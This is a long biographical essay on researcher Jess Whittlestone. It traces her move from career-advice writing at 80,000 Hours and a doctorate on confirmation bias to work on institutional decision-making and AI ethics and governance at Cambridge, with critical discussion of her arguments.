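# Jess Whittlestone: her career from behavioural science to AI policy

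## Oxford and 80,000 Hours, to 2013

Jess Whittlestone is a British researcher in AI policy, which concerns how governments and companies should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. She came to it from behavioural science, the study of how people actually make judgements and decisions, and before that from mathematics and philosophy.

Whittlestone graduated from Oxford in June 2012 and spent most of the following year at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches and advises on careers with high social impact. In autumn 2013 she began a doctorate in behavioural science at Warwick Business School. For one year of the doctorate she also worked part-time at the Behavioural Insights Team, a UK organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy. In 2018 she moved to Cambridge to work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which studies the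 effects of AI, and at its sister centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank that advises government on extreme risks, announced her as its Head of AI Policy in *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team* (2021). She started in March 2022, and by November 2025 her title was senior adviser.

### Leaving philosophy

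Sources describe Whittlestone's Oxford degree in two ways. CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021), an interview with a short biography, says she has a first-class degree in mathematics and philosophy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's staff page, *Dr Jess Whittlestone*, calls it a Masters, as she did in *Why I’m doing a PhD* (2013), a post for 80,000 Hours. Both could describe the same degree. Under the rules in the University of Oxford's *Handbook for the Undergraduate Course in Mathematics and Philosophy* (2014), students could leave after three years with a BA or stay for a fourth and take the MMathPhil, a master's degree that replaced the BA. All students received a class at the end of the third year, and those who stayed received a separate one at the end of the fourth. The handbook covers 2014–15, two years after she left, so this explanation is likely but not proven.

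In the CSER interview, nine years later, Whittlestone said that on graduating she had wanted to work on "something a bit less abstract" and more likely to do some good, though she was still drawn to big-picture questions. She described the same dissatisfaction, then less settled, in a testimonial she wrote before starting at Warwick, which is on her 80,000 Hours profile page, *Jess Whittlestone*. She had been considering research in philosophy of mind or cognitive science but doubted that it would help many people, and the careers usually thought of as ethical did not seem to fit her either. She came across 80,000 Hours in July 2012 and began an internship there in October.

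80,000 Hours was very new when Whittlestone found it in July 2012. William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd had met as students at Oxford, looked for advice on doing good through work, found little, and started giving talks on their own research. Todd told tbd.community, in *Making the Most of Your 80,000 Hours in the Office*, that he went full-time in July 2012. The organisation belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where time and money do the most good. It shared a parent charity with Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate at least a tenth of their income. The best-known idea of 80,000 Hours was "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job and donating a large part of the salary. MacAskill later described the heavy emphasis on this as "a marketing strategy", according to a post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, and said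 that only a small proportion of people should do it. Whittlestone took the ten per cent pledge but did not pursue earning to give.

Whittlestone said that 80,000 Hours had "revolutionised" the way she thought about her career. In a collection prepared for a grant application, 80,000 Hours (2014) used her as the second of fifteen examples of its influence, saying that she had switched from planning a PhD in philosophy to planning one in the psychology of decision-making. The staff admitted to choosing the more impressive cases among people they knew, and by then she had worked alongside them for a year. Her own testimonial shows that she already had doubts about philosophy and was considering cognitive science, which is fairly close to where she ended up, so the change is clearer in how she reasoned about the choice.

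### Advice on choosing a career

*Jess Whittlestone*, an undated profile on the effective altruism movement's website, credits her with "a key role" in developing 80,000 Hours' coaching process and research. The phrase is typical of a short biography, but her published work is consistent with it. The author archive at 80,000 Hours lists 34 blog posts by her between August 2012 and October 2013, more than two a month, including five interviews and three job notices. Later articles by 80,000 Hours staff reused her material. *Don't go with your gut (but check with it)* repeats her three conditions for trusting intuition word for word, and *4 biases to avoid in career decisions* covers much the same ground as a post she wrote in May 2013.

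Her first two posts were about her own dilemma: she wanted to do philosophy, but thought that a fair amount of it did little good and that she might do more by taking a well-paid quantitative job and donating. "I just don't want to do this," she wrote in part one of *Should we sacrifice doing what we love to make a difference?* She argued that the conflict is smaller than it looks because helping people is itself satisfying, and noted that volunteers report better health and happiness than other people. She also drew on the psychologist Martin Seligman, who distinguishes pleasure, engagement and meaning as routes to happiness, and on research in which engagement and meaning predicted life satisfaction better than pleasure did. Work aimed at a larger good provides meaning, she reasoned, so it should be satisfying.

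Part two (2012) argued in the other direction, that people who enjoy their work do it better, so even a strict altruist has reason to care about enjoyment. In an experiment at Warwick, participants were paid per set to add up five two-digit numbers, and those who had first watched a comedy clip completed more sets. A review of 300 studies found a correlation of 0.30 between job satisfaction and performance, after correcting for sampling and measurement error. In other experiments, people who had just found a coin in a payphone or received cookies in a library were more willing to help when asked.

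This is weak evidence for a claim about careers. A correlation of 0.30 means that satisfaction accounts for about 9% of the variation in performance, and doing well at a job may be what makes people like it. The volunteering evidence has the same problem because happy people volunteer more, a point partly conceded in part two. A comedy clip lifts someone's mood for only a few minutes, and the small laboratory studies come from a field in which many of the most popular findings have failed to replicate, as Whittlestone noted in a later review of academic careers. Better data would still leave a gap between meaning and impact, since a person can find deep meaning in work that helps hardly anyone, and effective altruists want to help as much as possible. Whittlestone acknowledged this gap, concluding that impact and happiness are closely connected but "separately important".

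In *Want to be successful?* (December 2012), she considered the odds of succeeding at all. She starts with a man she used to see on the morning train from Cambridge to London. He read serious books and gave up his seat, so she decided that he must run a charity, but he worked at an investment bank. She had judged him by his resemblance to a charity chief and ignored the base rate, which is how many bankers and how many charity chiefs take that train. A bright, hard-working law student makes the same mistake by putting the chance of becoming a partner in a big firm at 70%, when perhaps one law student in ten gets there.

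The one in ten was her guess, but if it is roughly right, 70% is far too high. One in ten is odds of 1 to 9, and 70% is odds of 7 to 3. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the student's qualities would have to be 21 times as common among future partners as among everyone else. At most 5% of the others could then have them, but more than 5% of law students are bright and hard-working.

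*How to judge your chances of success* (2012) turns the warning into a procedure. It advises readers to find out which traits predict success in the field, measure themselves on those traits as objectively as they can, and start from the success rate of people like them. Whittlestone's example is Daniel, a doctoral student at Yale who wants a tenured post. He should compare himself with other Ivy League doctoral students, and leave out both his irrelevant hair colour and his unreliable hunch about his rank in the class. If Daniel has decent evidence that he is unusually conscientious, he should take it into account, but nobody keeps figures on Ivy League students of exactly his conscientiousness. Whittlestone saw this problem and left the solution to a later post, but no later title in her archive looks like it. A 1991 meta-analysis supports conscientiousness as a predictor of success across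 many kinds of job, but for measuring it she could offer little beyond free online questionnaires, to be taken with "a pinch of salt".

In *When to “go with your gut” in career choice* (2013), Whittlestone drew on research to identify three conditions for reliable intuition: a predictable environment, experience of many similar decisions, and good feedback on those decisions. Large career decisions meet none of these conditions, because people make them once or twice in a lifetime, the job market keeps changing, and the results take months or years to show. Smaller judgements can meet them, so someone who has spent three summers in accounting firms and expects to dislike a fourth is probably right.

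Whittlestone acknowledged that she had found no research on intuition in career choice itself, so she was inferring from other settings, which seems reasonable. Her alternative, to list the relevant factors, score each option and compare, is more open to question. She cited a 1996 review by William Grove and Paul Meehl that compared formulas with expert judgement, but researchers can only make such comparisons where someone has recorded the outcomes. A graduate scoring five careers on six factors has no such record, and the lack of feedback that makes intuition unreliable also means that the graduate must choose the formula's weights partly by intuition. This objection doesn't undermine her more modest advice, which was to use the formula as a check on a decision that is rarely urgent.

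*Biases* (2013) draws these ideas together. People consider too few options, stay on a path because of what they have already put into it (the sunk cost fallacy), misjudge their chances, and rely too much on intuition. Whittlestone cited respectable sources: Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1974 paper on heuristics, a 1985 study of sunk costs, and a handbook chapter on narrow thinking. She linked them to careers only by remarking that "there's no reason to believe this doesn't include career decisions". That may be true, but a reader deciding whether to overhaul a career plan needs to know how large these errors are in careers, and she cited no study that measured it. Her advice is also inconsistent. She wrote that talking a decision over with people does little against sunk costs, but a few lines later recommended justifying the decision to someone else. Her doctorate later left her with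 a kinder view of human reasoning, and she told CSER that she did not think the research painted as dire a picture as people often claim.

### The case for a doctorate

By the time she published *Why I'm doing a PhD*, in October 2013, she had applied the procedure to her own career. She had talked to more than twenty people and narrowed the choice to going to Warwick or staying at 80,000 Hours.

In the post, which does not mention AI, she wrote that she wanted to do as much good as she could but did not know which causes mattered most, and was even less sure which would matter most in ten or twenty years. She was sympathetic to the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that people should weigh the effects of their actions on the far future, but was wary of committing to any one cause. She therefore put "career capital" first, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that would let her take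 good opportunities later. In the meantime she favoured work that would be useful whichever cause turned out to matter most, such as improving people's rationality.

The comparison was close. Staying at 80,000 Hours looked better for immediate impact, though she thought the difference might be small. Skills had at first seemed one of the best reasons for a PhD, but she ended up unable to say which option was better for them. Warwick would teach her to design studies and analyse data, while 80,000 Hours had already taught her management and public speaking. The PhD looked slightly better for contacts. She feared losing touch with the people she knew, but she also worried that their lack of experience and diversity would leave her with blind spots. The PhD was also better for credentials, because she could still return to a non-profit with a doctorate but would find academia and some foundations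 very hard to enter without one.

Whittlestone's choice depended on two narrow margins and on her decision to give later impact more weight than present impact, which she admitted in a footnote might be wrong. Her interest in the work hardly affected the choice. In August 2012 she had ruled out neuroscience because she could not imagine being passionate about laboratory work, but fourteen months later she wrote that her preferences were "much more malleable" than she had thought.

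Ten months after telling readers to begin with the base rate, Whittlestone gave no figure for how many doctoral students finish or how many find academic posts. In her defence, she was "by no means certain" that she wanted to be an academic. But academia and life as a public intellectual were both on her list of long-term aims, and the value of a doctorate for either depends on those odds.

She supplied them five years later in *Academic research*, a career review published under her name by 80,000 Hours in October 2018 and updated in December 2023. Between 41% and 78% of people who start a PhD finish within ten years, depending on the field. Fewer than 15% of new American PhDs in science, engineering and health found a tenure-track post within three years, and in Britain about 3.5% of people with a science PhD reach a permanent research position in academia. The review also offers a partial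 answer for Daniel at Yale. A quarter of institutions produce between 71% and 86% of tenure-track staff in the three fields studied. On the review's rough assumptions, this raises a 15% chance to between 29% and 47% for graduates of that top quarter.

The advice changed too. In 2013 uncertainty was her main reason for starting a PhD, but the review treats it as a reason to wait. It recommends going straight into graduate study if you are about 80% confident that academia is your best option, and spending a year or two trying other things first if you are nearer 40%. It lists the long training as a drawback, because some problems are urgent and a specialist may find it harder to change direction. It also recommends deciding in advance what would make you leave, which her 2013 post never did. Her own path fits the review's advice fairly well, since she spent a year at 80,000 Hours before enrolling,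 though she was far from 80% sure of academia when she enrolled.

The review also discusses advising government, a route to impact that was not among her long-term aims in 2013. Whittlestone, who had by then advised government herself, listed behavioural science among the fields in which policymakers often look for expert help. She wrote that several people known to 80,000 Hours had advised government early in their careers, even during a PhD.

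## The Warwick doctorate and the work on institutions, 2013 to 2017

At Warwick, Whittlestone studied confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Her thesis, "The importance of making assumptions: why confirmation is not necessarily a bias", defends much of this behaviour. In 2013 she had been warning readers of 80,000 Hours about flaws in their reasoning, and she later wrote that a few years earlier she would not have expected to sympathise with her thesis's conclusions.

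### The thesis on confirmation bias

Psychologists have mostly treated confirmation bias as common and harmful. *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1998 review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson for this view. Nickerson ranked confirmation bias among the most harmful cognitive biases.

In the best-known experiment, from 1960, Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. He asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three, and told them whether each set fitted. Most people guessed something like "numbers going up by two", tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, heard "yes" every time, and announced their guess. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only 6 of the 29 participants found it without first announcing a wrong one. The usual interpretation is that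 people look for support for their ideas and don't try to refute them.

That reading is too quick, because someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 expects a "yes" but could hear a "no", which would refute the guess. This didn't happen in Wason's task because his rule was broader than the guess, so every set that fitted the guess also fitted the rule. If the rule had been "even numbers going up by two", the same person might have tried 3, 5, 7 and found the mistake at once. Psychologists call testing examples that fit the guess a positive test strategy. It works well in many ordinary situations but fails in Wason's task.

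The more closely Whittlestone examined the standard evidence for confirmation bias, the weaker most of it looked to her. Her main complaint was that many researchers called judgements biased without naming the standard they were judging by or describing what a better judgement would have looked like. She kept finding papers that interpreted the classic results as rational under slightly different assumptions, and she often thought these papers were better argued. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. They write that behaviour that is irrational under one model of belief may be rational under another, so they count something as a bias only relative to a model they specify.

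The choice of model strongly affects the interpretation of a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better, and participants reported that their views had moved further apart. If Bayes' rule is applied only to the death penalty, and the quality of the studies is taken as given, participants should have given both studies equal weight and were biased. But people are usually unsure how far to trust a source, and what a source reports is evidence about its reliability. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning*. He would believe a friend in Berkeley who reported a coyote near her house, but if she reported a polar bear, he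 would assume that she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating.

### An illustration in numbers

The following illustration is not Whittlestone's. Someone is 90% sure that a medical treatment works and then reads a study of it. There is a 70% chance that the study is reliable, in which case it reports the truth. Otherwise its result is no better than a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the study is reliable depends on what it found:

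- If it found that the treatment works: (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.63 / 0.78, or 81%.
- If it found that the treatment fails: (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.07 / 0.22, or 32%.

A perfectly rational reader trusts the study far more when it agrees with her, which looks just like confirmation bias to an observer. But a negative result should still lower her confidence that the treatment works. If the treatment does work, the negative result must have been a coin toss, so the probability that the treatment works and the study comes out negative is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135. Dividing this by 0.22, the total probability of a negative result, gives 61%, down from her initial 90%. A second, independent negative study would lower her confidence to 22%.

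It doesn't excuse everything in the death penalty experiment either. Suppose she reads one positive study and one negative study, and at first thinks them equally likely to be reliable. She ends up 74% sure that the positive study was reliable and only 8% sure that the negative one was. Yet her belief in the treatment is still exactly 90%, because the two results cancel out.

To become more extreme on this evidence, she has to make a mistake. She could use her initial belief to adjust her ratings of the studies, up to 81% and down to 32%, and then put those ratings into Bayes' rule as though they were independent of that belief. Her confidence would then rise to 98%. A sceptic who started at 10% and did the same would fall to 2%. Each would have used their prior belief twice, to rate the evidence and to draw the conclusion. Lord, Ross and Lepper identified this error. In a passage that Pilgrim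 and colleagues quote, they accept that people must interpret new evidence in the light of what they know, but fault their participants for using the evidence they had slanted in this way to strengthen the belief that slanted it. Two sides can still rationally grow further apart if they also differ on something else, such as how much they trust scientists.

Pilgrim and colleagues argue that people make a version of this mistake because the correct method requires too much memory. In their example, Alice has no view on vaccines until her neighbour Bob tells her that they are dangerous. She becomes slightly warier. When he repeats it the next week, his warning fits what she now half believes, so she trusts him more. After several weeks she is convinced that vaccines are dangerous and that Bob is very reliable. She has forgotten that she based each belief on the other, and she dismisses a news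 report that vaccines are safe.

But a reader who looks for faults in the negative study because she sells the treatment, or because she would hate to have been wrong, is defending a belief she wants to keep, not estimating the study's reliability. Nickerson separated such cases from those in which people favour a hypothesis without any stake in it. Hahn and Harris (2014) recount a related distinction by an earlier writer, MacDougall, who thought that selective attention was unavoidable and no cause for concern, but that distorted evaluation of what one had noticed was "an altogether different matter". If New World Encyclopedia's *Confirmation bias* is right that the effect is strongest for desired outcomes and emotionally charged issues, motive can't be a minor exception. The illustration also takes the initial 90% as given, and if the reader had no good grounds for it, careful updating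 leaves the error in her revised belief.

Whittlestone concluded that the influence of prior beliefs on reasoning may well be adaptive in many situations, and that being more open-minded is not always better. Nobody can start without assumptions, and setting beliefs aside for a while takes people enormous mental effort, if they can do it at all. She had previously seen this influence only as a failing, but she came to see a trade-off between the benefits of holding assumptions and those of an open mind.

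This is persuasive up to a point, but a theorist who is free to choose people's prior beliefs and their assumptions about sources can make almost any pattern of judgement come out rational. Finding one such model doesn't show that people reason that way, but it does show that an experiment can't prove them irrational until somebody has measured those beliefs. It therefore supports Whittlestone's complaint about missing standards more than it supports a general defence of human reasoning.

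### The Behavioural Insights Team and journalism

Whittlestone told CSER that she took her part-time job at the Behavioural Insights Team to ground herself in the world outside academia. According to her University of Cambridge profile, she advised several departments, especially on foreign policy and security, about how to apply behavioural science, use evidence and evaluate policies. She also wrote for Aeon, Quartz and Vox as a freelance journalist.

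Several of her projects for the team concerned data science and machine learning, in which a computer learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer has written. She was struck by how keen policymakers were to use these tools without really understanding what they could and couldn't do. Meanwhile DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was producing impressive results, and people in policy circles had begun to ask about the technology's wider effects. By the end of this period she was fairly convinced that AI would have an enormous impact on society.

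Her thesis was about how individuals make decisions, but she came to think that how societies and institutions make them was even more important. She told CSER that this was her initial reason for working on AI, because if the technology was going to shape the future, somebody had to make good decisions about developing and governing it. She was also drawn by the possibility that AI could help people make better decisions.

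### The 2017 profile

Whittlestone set out the case for working on institutions in a "problem profile" for 80,000 Hours. The organisation uses these profiles to compare problems that readers might spend their careers on. It considers each problem's scale (how much good a solution would do), neglectedness (how few people are working on the problem), and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring).

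80,000 Hours first published the profile on 25 September 2017. The current version, *Improving decision making in key institutions*, dates from March 2023. Other people revised it, adapting much of the text from Whittlestone's original, for which they thank her. In *ardenlk's shortform*, the staff member ardenlk described the rewrite as one of a set of quick updates to pages that the organisation had no time to research at length.

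80,000 Hours' *New problem profile* introduced the original profile to readers in October 2017 with the example of the American invasion of Iraq. According to the article, the intelligence community had called it "highly probable" that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction, and policymakers took this to mean near certainty. The phrase could just as easily have meant 80% or 70%. At 70%, there would be a 30% chance that the weapons didn't exist, which is a large chance to ignore when deciding whether to go to war. The article also gives a second explanation, that the government had already decided to invade and this decision shaped the intelligence. That would be motivated reasoning, which a defence of confirmation bias does not address.

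The two explanations call for different remedies. Numbers would have helped if the trouble was a vague phrase, but if the government had already made up its mind, it would probably have treated an exact 70% the same way as "highly probable", and the remedy has to lie in the incentives of the people involved. The article mentions both better predictions and better incentives as ways to improve institutions, but the techniques Whittlestone later stressed deal mainly with prediction.

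Whittlestone argued that the problem was large in scale because better decisions in important institutions could help with almost every other problem, including problems nobody has noticed yet. She also thought the stakes were rising. In *Improving institutional decision-making* (Whittlestone, 2017), she observed that today's institutions look much like the ones that failed in the two world wars, while the worst disasters they have to prevent are several orders of magnitude larger. On these grounds, she placed the problem "among the most pressing problems to work on". The 2023 revision of the profile is more guarded. It still recommends the area, but with less confidence than other areas, because the people consulted for it disagreed a lot about what to focus on.

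Neglectedness is hard to judge for a problem this broad. The revisers guessed that between 100 and 1,000 people worked full-time on the approaches they found most exciting. Many more researchers and consultants help organisations make better decisions generally, for example by improving how companies hire. Firms would profit from better forecasts, so one would expect more of them to have bought the techniques if they work as well as their advocates hope. The revisers accepted that this might count against forecasting methods, but pointed out that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, often conflict with American gambling law.

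### Calibration training and explicit forecasts

The case for tractability rested largely on calibration training and explicit forecasts, which Whittlestone also presented that autumn in London at EA Global, effective altruism's conference series. According to the summary of her talk that EA Global posted on 3 November 2017, research suggests that they "may lead to substantial improvements".

A person is well calibrated if the things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. In calibration training, people answer many questions, give each answer a probability, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. An explicit forecast is a prediction with a number and a date, so anyone can check it later. Whittlestone had found that the research on confirmation bias lacked a stated standard for calling a judgement good or bad, and both practices supply one.

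Forecasting researchers usually score a forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose events described as "highly probable" happen 80% of the time. A policymaker who takes the phrase to mean certainty has an average squared error of 0.20, and one who takes it to mean 80% has an average squared error of 0.16, a fifth lower.

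The strongest evidence on training comes from forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community began funding in 2011. The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning had improved its forecasters' scores by a modest 6 to 11% compared with an untrained group, in each of four years. The project also found that some people, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, were unusually accurate, and that their combined predictions tended to be more accurate than those of the best individuals.

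The evidence is thinner for the decisions that mattered most to Whittlestone's argument. As the 2023 revisers note, most calibration training uses trivia questions, and researchers don't yet know how well the skill carries over to real judgements. Forecasters have made the most progress on well-defined questions about the near future. In Tetlock's earlier research, published in 2005, professionals who estimated the probability of political events up to five years ahead often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even random guessing.

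Calibration training depends on much the same conditions that Whittlestone had set out for reliable intuition in 2013, above all many similar decisions and good feedback. An intelligence agency makes enough routine judgements to measure how accurate its analysts are, and that seems a good reason to do it. But a government very rarely decides whether to start a major war, and a single outcome can't show whether 80% was the right probability.

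Getting institutions to adopt the practices may be harder than showing that they work. Accurate forecasts take effort now and can embarrass senior people, while their benefits are distant and hard to demonstrate. The revisers thought it plausible that overcoming bureaucratic barriers matters more than inventing better techniques. They also argued that someone who cares mainly about one problem, such as climate change, would usually do better to work on it directly.

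### Better decisions and bad aims

Whittlestone's profile drew others to the subject, including Ian David Moss, a consultant to foundations and government agencies, who later wrote that its emphasis on decisions was a large part of the attraction. In his experience, organisations had career tracks and training for strategy, operations and evaluation but assumed that everyone already knew how to make decisions. He started a Facebook group in 2018, which grew to nearly 900 members, and then joined two others in a volunteer working group. Moss, Clayton and Green set out the working group's plans for 2021, which included ranking the world's most important institutions and reviewing which methods improve their decisions. Whittlestone commented on a draft of the plans.

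The group pointed out that her profile had called for improving "key institutions" without defining them. Moss and colleagues proposed a first definition, which covered centrally managed bodies able to allocate disproportionate funds, or to set rules, incentives and norms that affect many lives. They also listed six parts of a good decision, from framing the question and settling on goals to acting on the result. Calibration and forecasting relate mainly to two of the six, gathering information and reasoning from it. They thought one of the most important open questions was still whether any method could reliably make a difference at scale.

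Critics within effective altruism raised a more basic objection. They read the profile as neutral about institutions' aims, since it recommended better decisions without proposing to change those aims. But the good an institution does depends on both its aims and its competence, roughly as a product of the two. If the aims are harmful, greater competence multiplies the harm, as when better forecasting helps a ministry plan an unjust war.

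One answer is to help only institutions whose aims are already decent. Somebody then has to judge those aims, and it becomes much more important to say which institutions are "key". Moss and colleagues went further and defined the field to cover both the technical quality of decisions and their alignment with the values of effective altruism. According to Effective Thesis' *Improving Institutional Decision-making*, the Effective Institutions Project similarly pairs altruistic motivation with technical competence. When the project asked for comments on a definition of this kind, 43 people replied, and a large majority disliked the part about alignment. Their most common worry was that outsiders would be suspicious of a movement that wanted to align institutions with its own ideology. Several wanted the work to serve each institution's own preferences, which is open to the original objection.

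There is a better answer for the disasters Whittlestone had in mind. Hardly any government wants an accidental nuclear war or an uncontrolled pandemic, so even a selfish government would probably do more to avoid them if it foresaw them more clearly. This argument doesn't require anyone to approve of the government's other aims. It works less well where one side expects to gain from the harm, and it is of little help with Iraq if the decision to invade came before the intelligence.

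## Cambridge research on AI ethics and governance, 2018 to 2022

In early 2018, Whittlestone applied for a postdoctoral job in AI policy at CFI. She stayed in Cambridge for four years and remained interested in how institutions make decisions.

### The Cambridge posts

Whittlestone began as a postdoctoral research associate and was a senior research associate by April 2021. According to CSER, by the time she left she was a senior research fellow and deputy director of AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme on the long-term impacts of AI that CFI and CSER run together.

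CSER studies whatever might cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including climate change, disease and war. CFI focuses on AI and studies effects of every size. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* gives examples ranging from discrimination by algorithms to automated warfare. Both centres study extreme risks from AI, and they have had close ties from the beginning. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust funded CFI on a proposal developed with CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

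In *Bridging the technical-policy gap for trustworthy AI*, a 2018 talk, Whittlestone listed three ways AI policy could fail. Governments could regulate so heavily that they lost the benefits of AI, mishandle known problems, or fail to anticipate new ones. She linked the third failure to a gap between senior policymakers, very few of whom had technical expertise, and AI developers, most of whom took no part in policy.

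By 2021 this worry had broadened. She told CSER that AI was developing too quickly for governments to wait for harms and then react. She thought society was better at producing powerful technologies than at adapting its institutions to them, so even if humanity handled AI well, it might be unprepared for some other threat. She wanted to improve collective competence in general, including by finding ways to hold powerful actors accountable and give more people a voice. This develops her 2017 argument that better decisions would help even with problems nobody has noticed yet.

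### Ethical principles and their conflicts

When Whittlestone arrived at CFI, many organisations were publishing ethical principles for AI. Google, a House of Lords committee and a conference at Asilomar in California had all produced lists by June 2018, and they largely agreed that AI should serve the common good, harm nobody, and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy.

Whittlestone wrote *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* with three others at CFI, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova and Stephen Cave, for a conference in Hawaii in January 2019. They argued that agreement on principles settled very little. They thought that almost everyone could accept a phrase like "the benefit of humanity" because it commits them to almost nothing. People also mean different things by fairness. A promise not to build autonomous weapons is specific enough to hold a company to, but it covers only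 one sector and many people reject it.

They mainly argued that principles conflict as soon as someone applies them. The House of Lords committee had said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Yet some programs could already diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but could not necessarily provide such an explanation.

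Suppose that 100 of a hospital's patients have a serious disease, and that an opaque program finds 95 of them while a simpler program whose reasoning doctors can follow finds 88. The committee's rule would leave seven more patients undiagnosed. But if following the simpler program's reasoning helps doctors spot half of the 12 cases it misses, the total rises to 94 and the conflict almost disappears.

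Whittlestone and her co-authors distinguished strict trade-offs, in which more of one value always means less of another, from conflicts that exist only because of current technology or institutions. Research may resolve the second kind, and computer scientists were already trying to make accurate systems easier to interpret. But a hospital that has to choose a program this year can't wait for that work. It can use the opaque program and accept that patients will find a diagnosis hard to challenge, or hold off and accept that it will miss some cases.

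When the trade-off is strict, they wrote, somebody has to make a political choice. Weighing costs and benefits helps, but the numbers often contain hidden value judgements, so they also called for extensive public engagement. Their case for public engagement is the least developed part of the argument, because the paper has no rule for deciding between groups that want different things. A consultation may well find, for example, that patients whose diagnosis was missed want accuracy and patients who were misdiagnosed want explanations.

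According to AI: Futures and Responsibility's *Research themes*, Whittlestone soon wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others about the ethics of using AI against Covid-19, when there was great pressure to deploy systems quickly. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of 'principles'* meanwhile announced a longer report on the same theme. That report also called for research on how these technologies affect disadvantaged groups.

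The 2019 criticism has held up well. Later work in AI ethics produced many detailed guidelines and tools for applying principles, but people who use them still have to decide how far one principle should give way to another.

### Near-term and long-term concerns

Researchers at the time often sorted themselves into those who worked on "near-term" issues, such as biased algorithms and data privacy, and those who worked on "long-term" ones, such as machines more intelligent than people. Carina Prunkl, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that this division treated four separate questions as one.

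The table lists the four questions and applies them to one risk, loan-assessment software that wrongly rejects more people from a poor minority. A family that can't get a mortgage has less to leave to its children, who are then less able to get one themselves. The example is not from the paper, but Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether injustices caused by current algorithms could have irreversible effects on inequality.

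| Dimension | What it asks | Biased lending software |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Does the issue come from current AI or from much more advanced systems? | Current AI |
| Impacts | Are the effects immediate, or much further in the future? | Both: refusals now, and a wider wealth gap in 40 years |
| Certainty | Are the effects well understood or speculative? | Bias in algorithms is well documented, but its effect over generations is speculative |
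| Extremity | Are the effects particularly large in scale? | Small if one bank uses the software, large if most lenders do |

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that the whole field was classing AI risks as either near-term or long-term, and so neglecting the long-term effects of AI that already existed. Both placed their own research mainly in this neglected area. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) later extended the idea, arguing that the social and political harms of existing systems could make other existential risks worse.

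The two labels also led people to misunderstand what they disagreed about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had claimed that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, but never that it was coming soon. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni challenged his claim by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and useful yet, which the survey could not settle.

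All four dimensions are matters of degree, and they are not fully independent. Research on the largest possible harms usually has to be more speculative, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that this trade-off was a central cause of the split between the two communities. They asked researchers to state their assumptions openly, much as Whittlestone had asked psychologists to say what standard they were using when they called a judgement biased.

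Their terms did not unite the field, and although researchers now more often speak of "AI ethics" and "AI safety", the two communities remain far apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers by how they dealt with the other field, and 95.4% did not seriously engage with it. Only 32 papers were openly hostile, so most researchers seem to ignore the other field rather than oppose it. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), conferences on machine learning and language processing published 97.1% of the safety papers in its sample.

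### Competition for attention

A critic could accept all four distinctions and still argue that the two sets of concerns compete, because a minister who spends an hour on superintelligence has one less hour for biased lending. An article in Scientific American said that companies' reports on existential risk "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention and funding.

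Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper doesn't answer this, because it shows that two concerns overlap, not how to divide a budget between them. But limited attention isn't enough to support the reply, because talk of extinction might draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or make people more worried about every kind of AI.

Prunkl later co-authored *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which disputes the accusation step by step. One version holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the fear. Even if the talk did increase hype, that would not mean anyone stopped dealing with current harms.

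The best direct evidence is about the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

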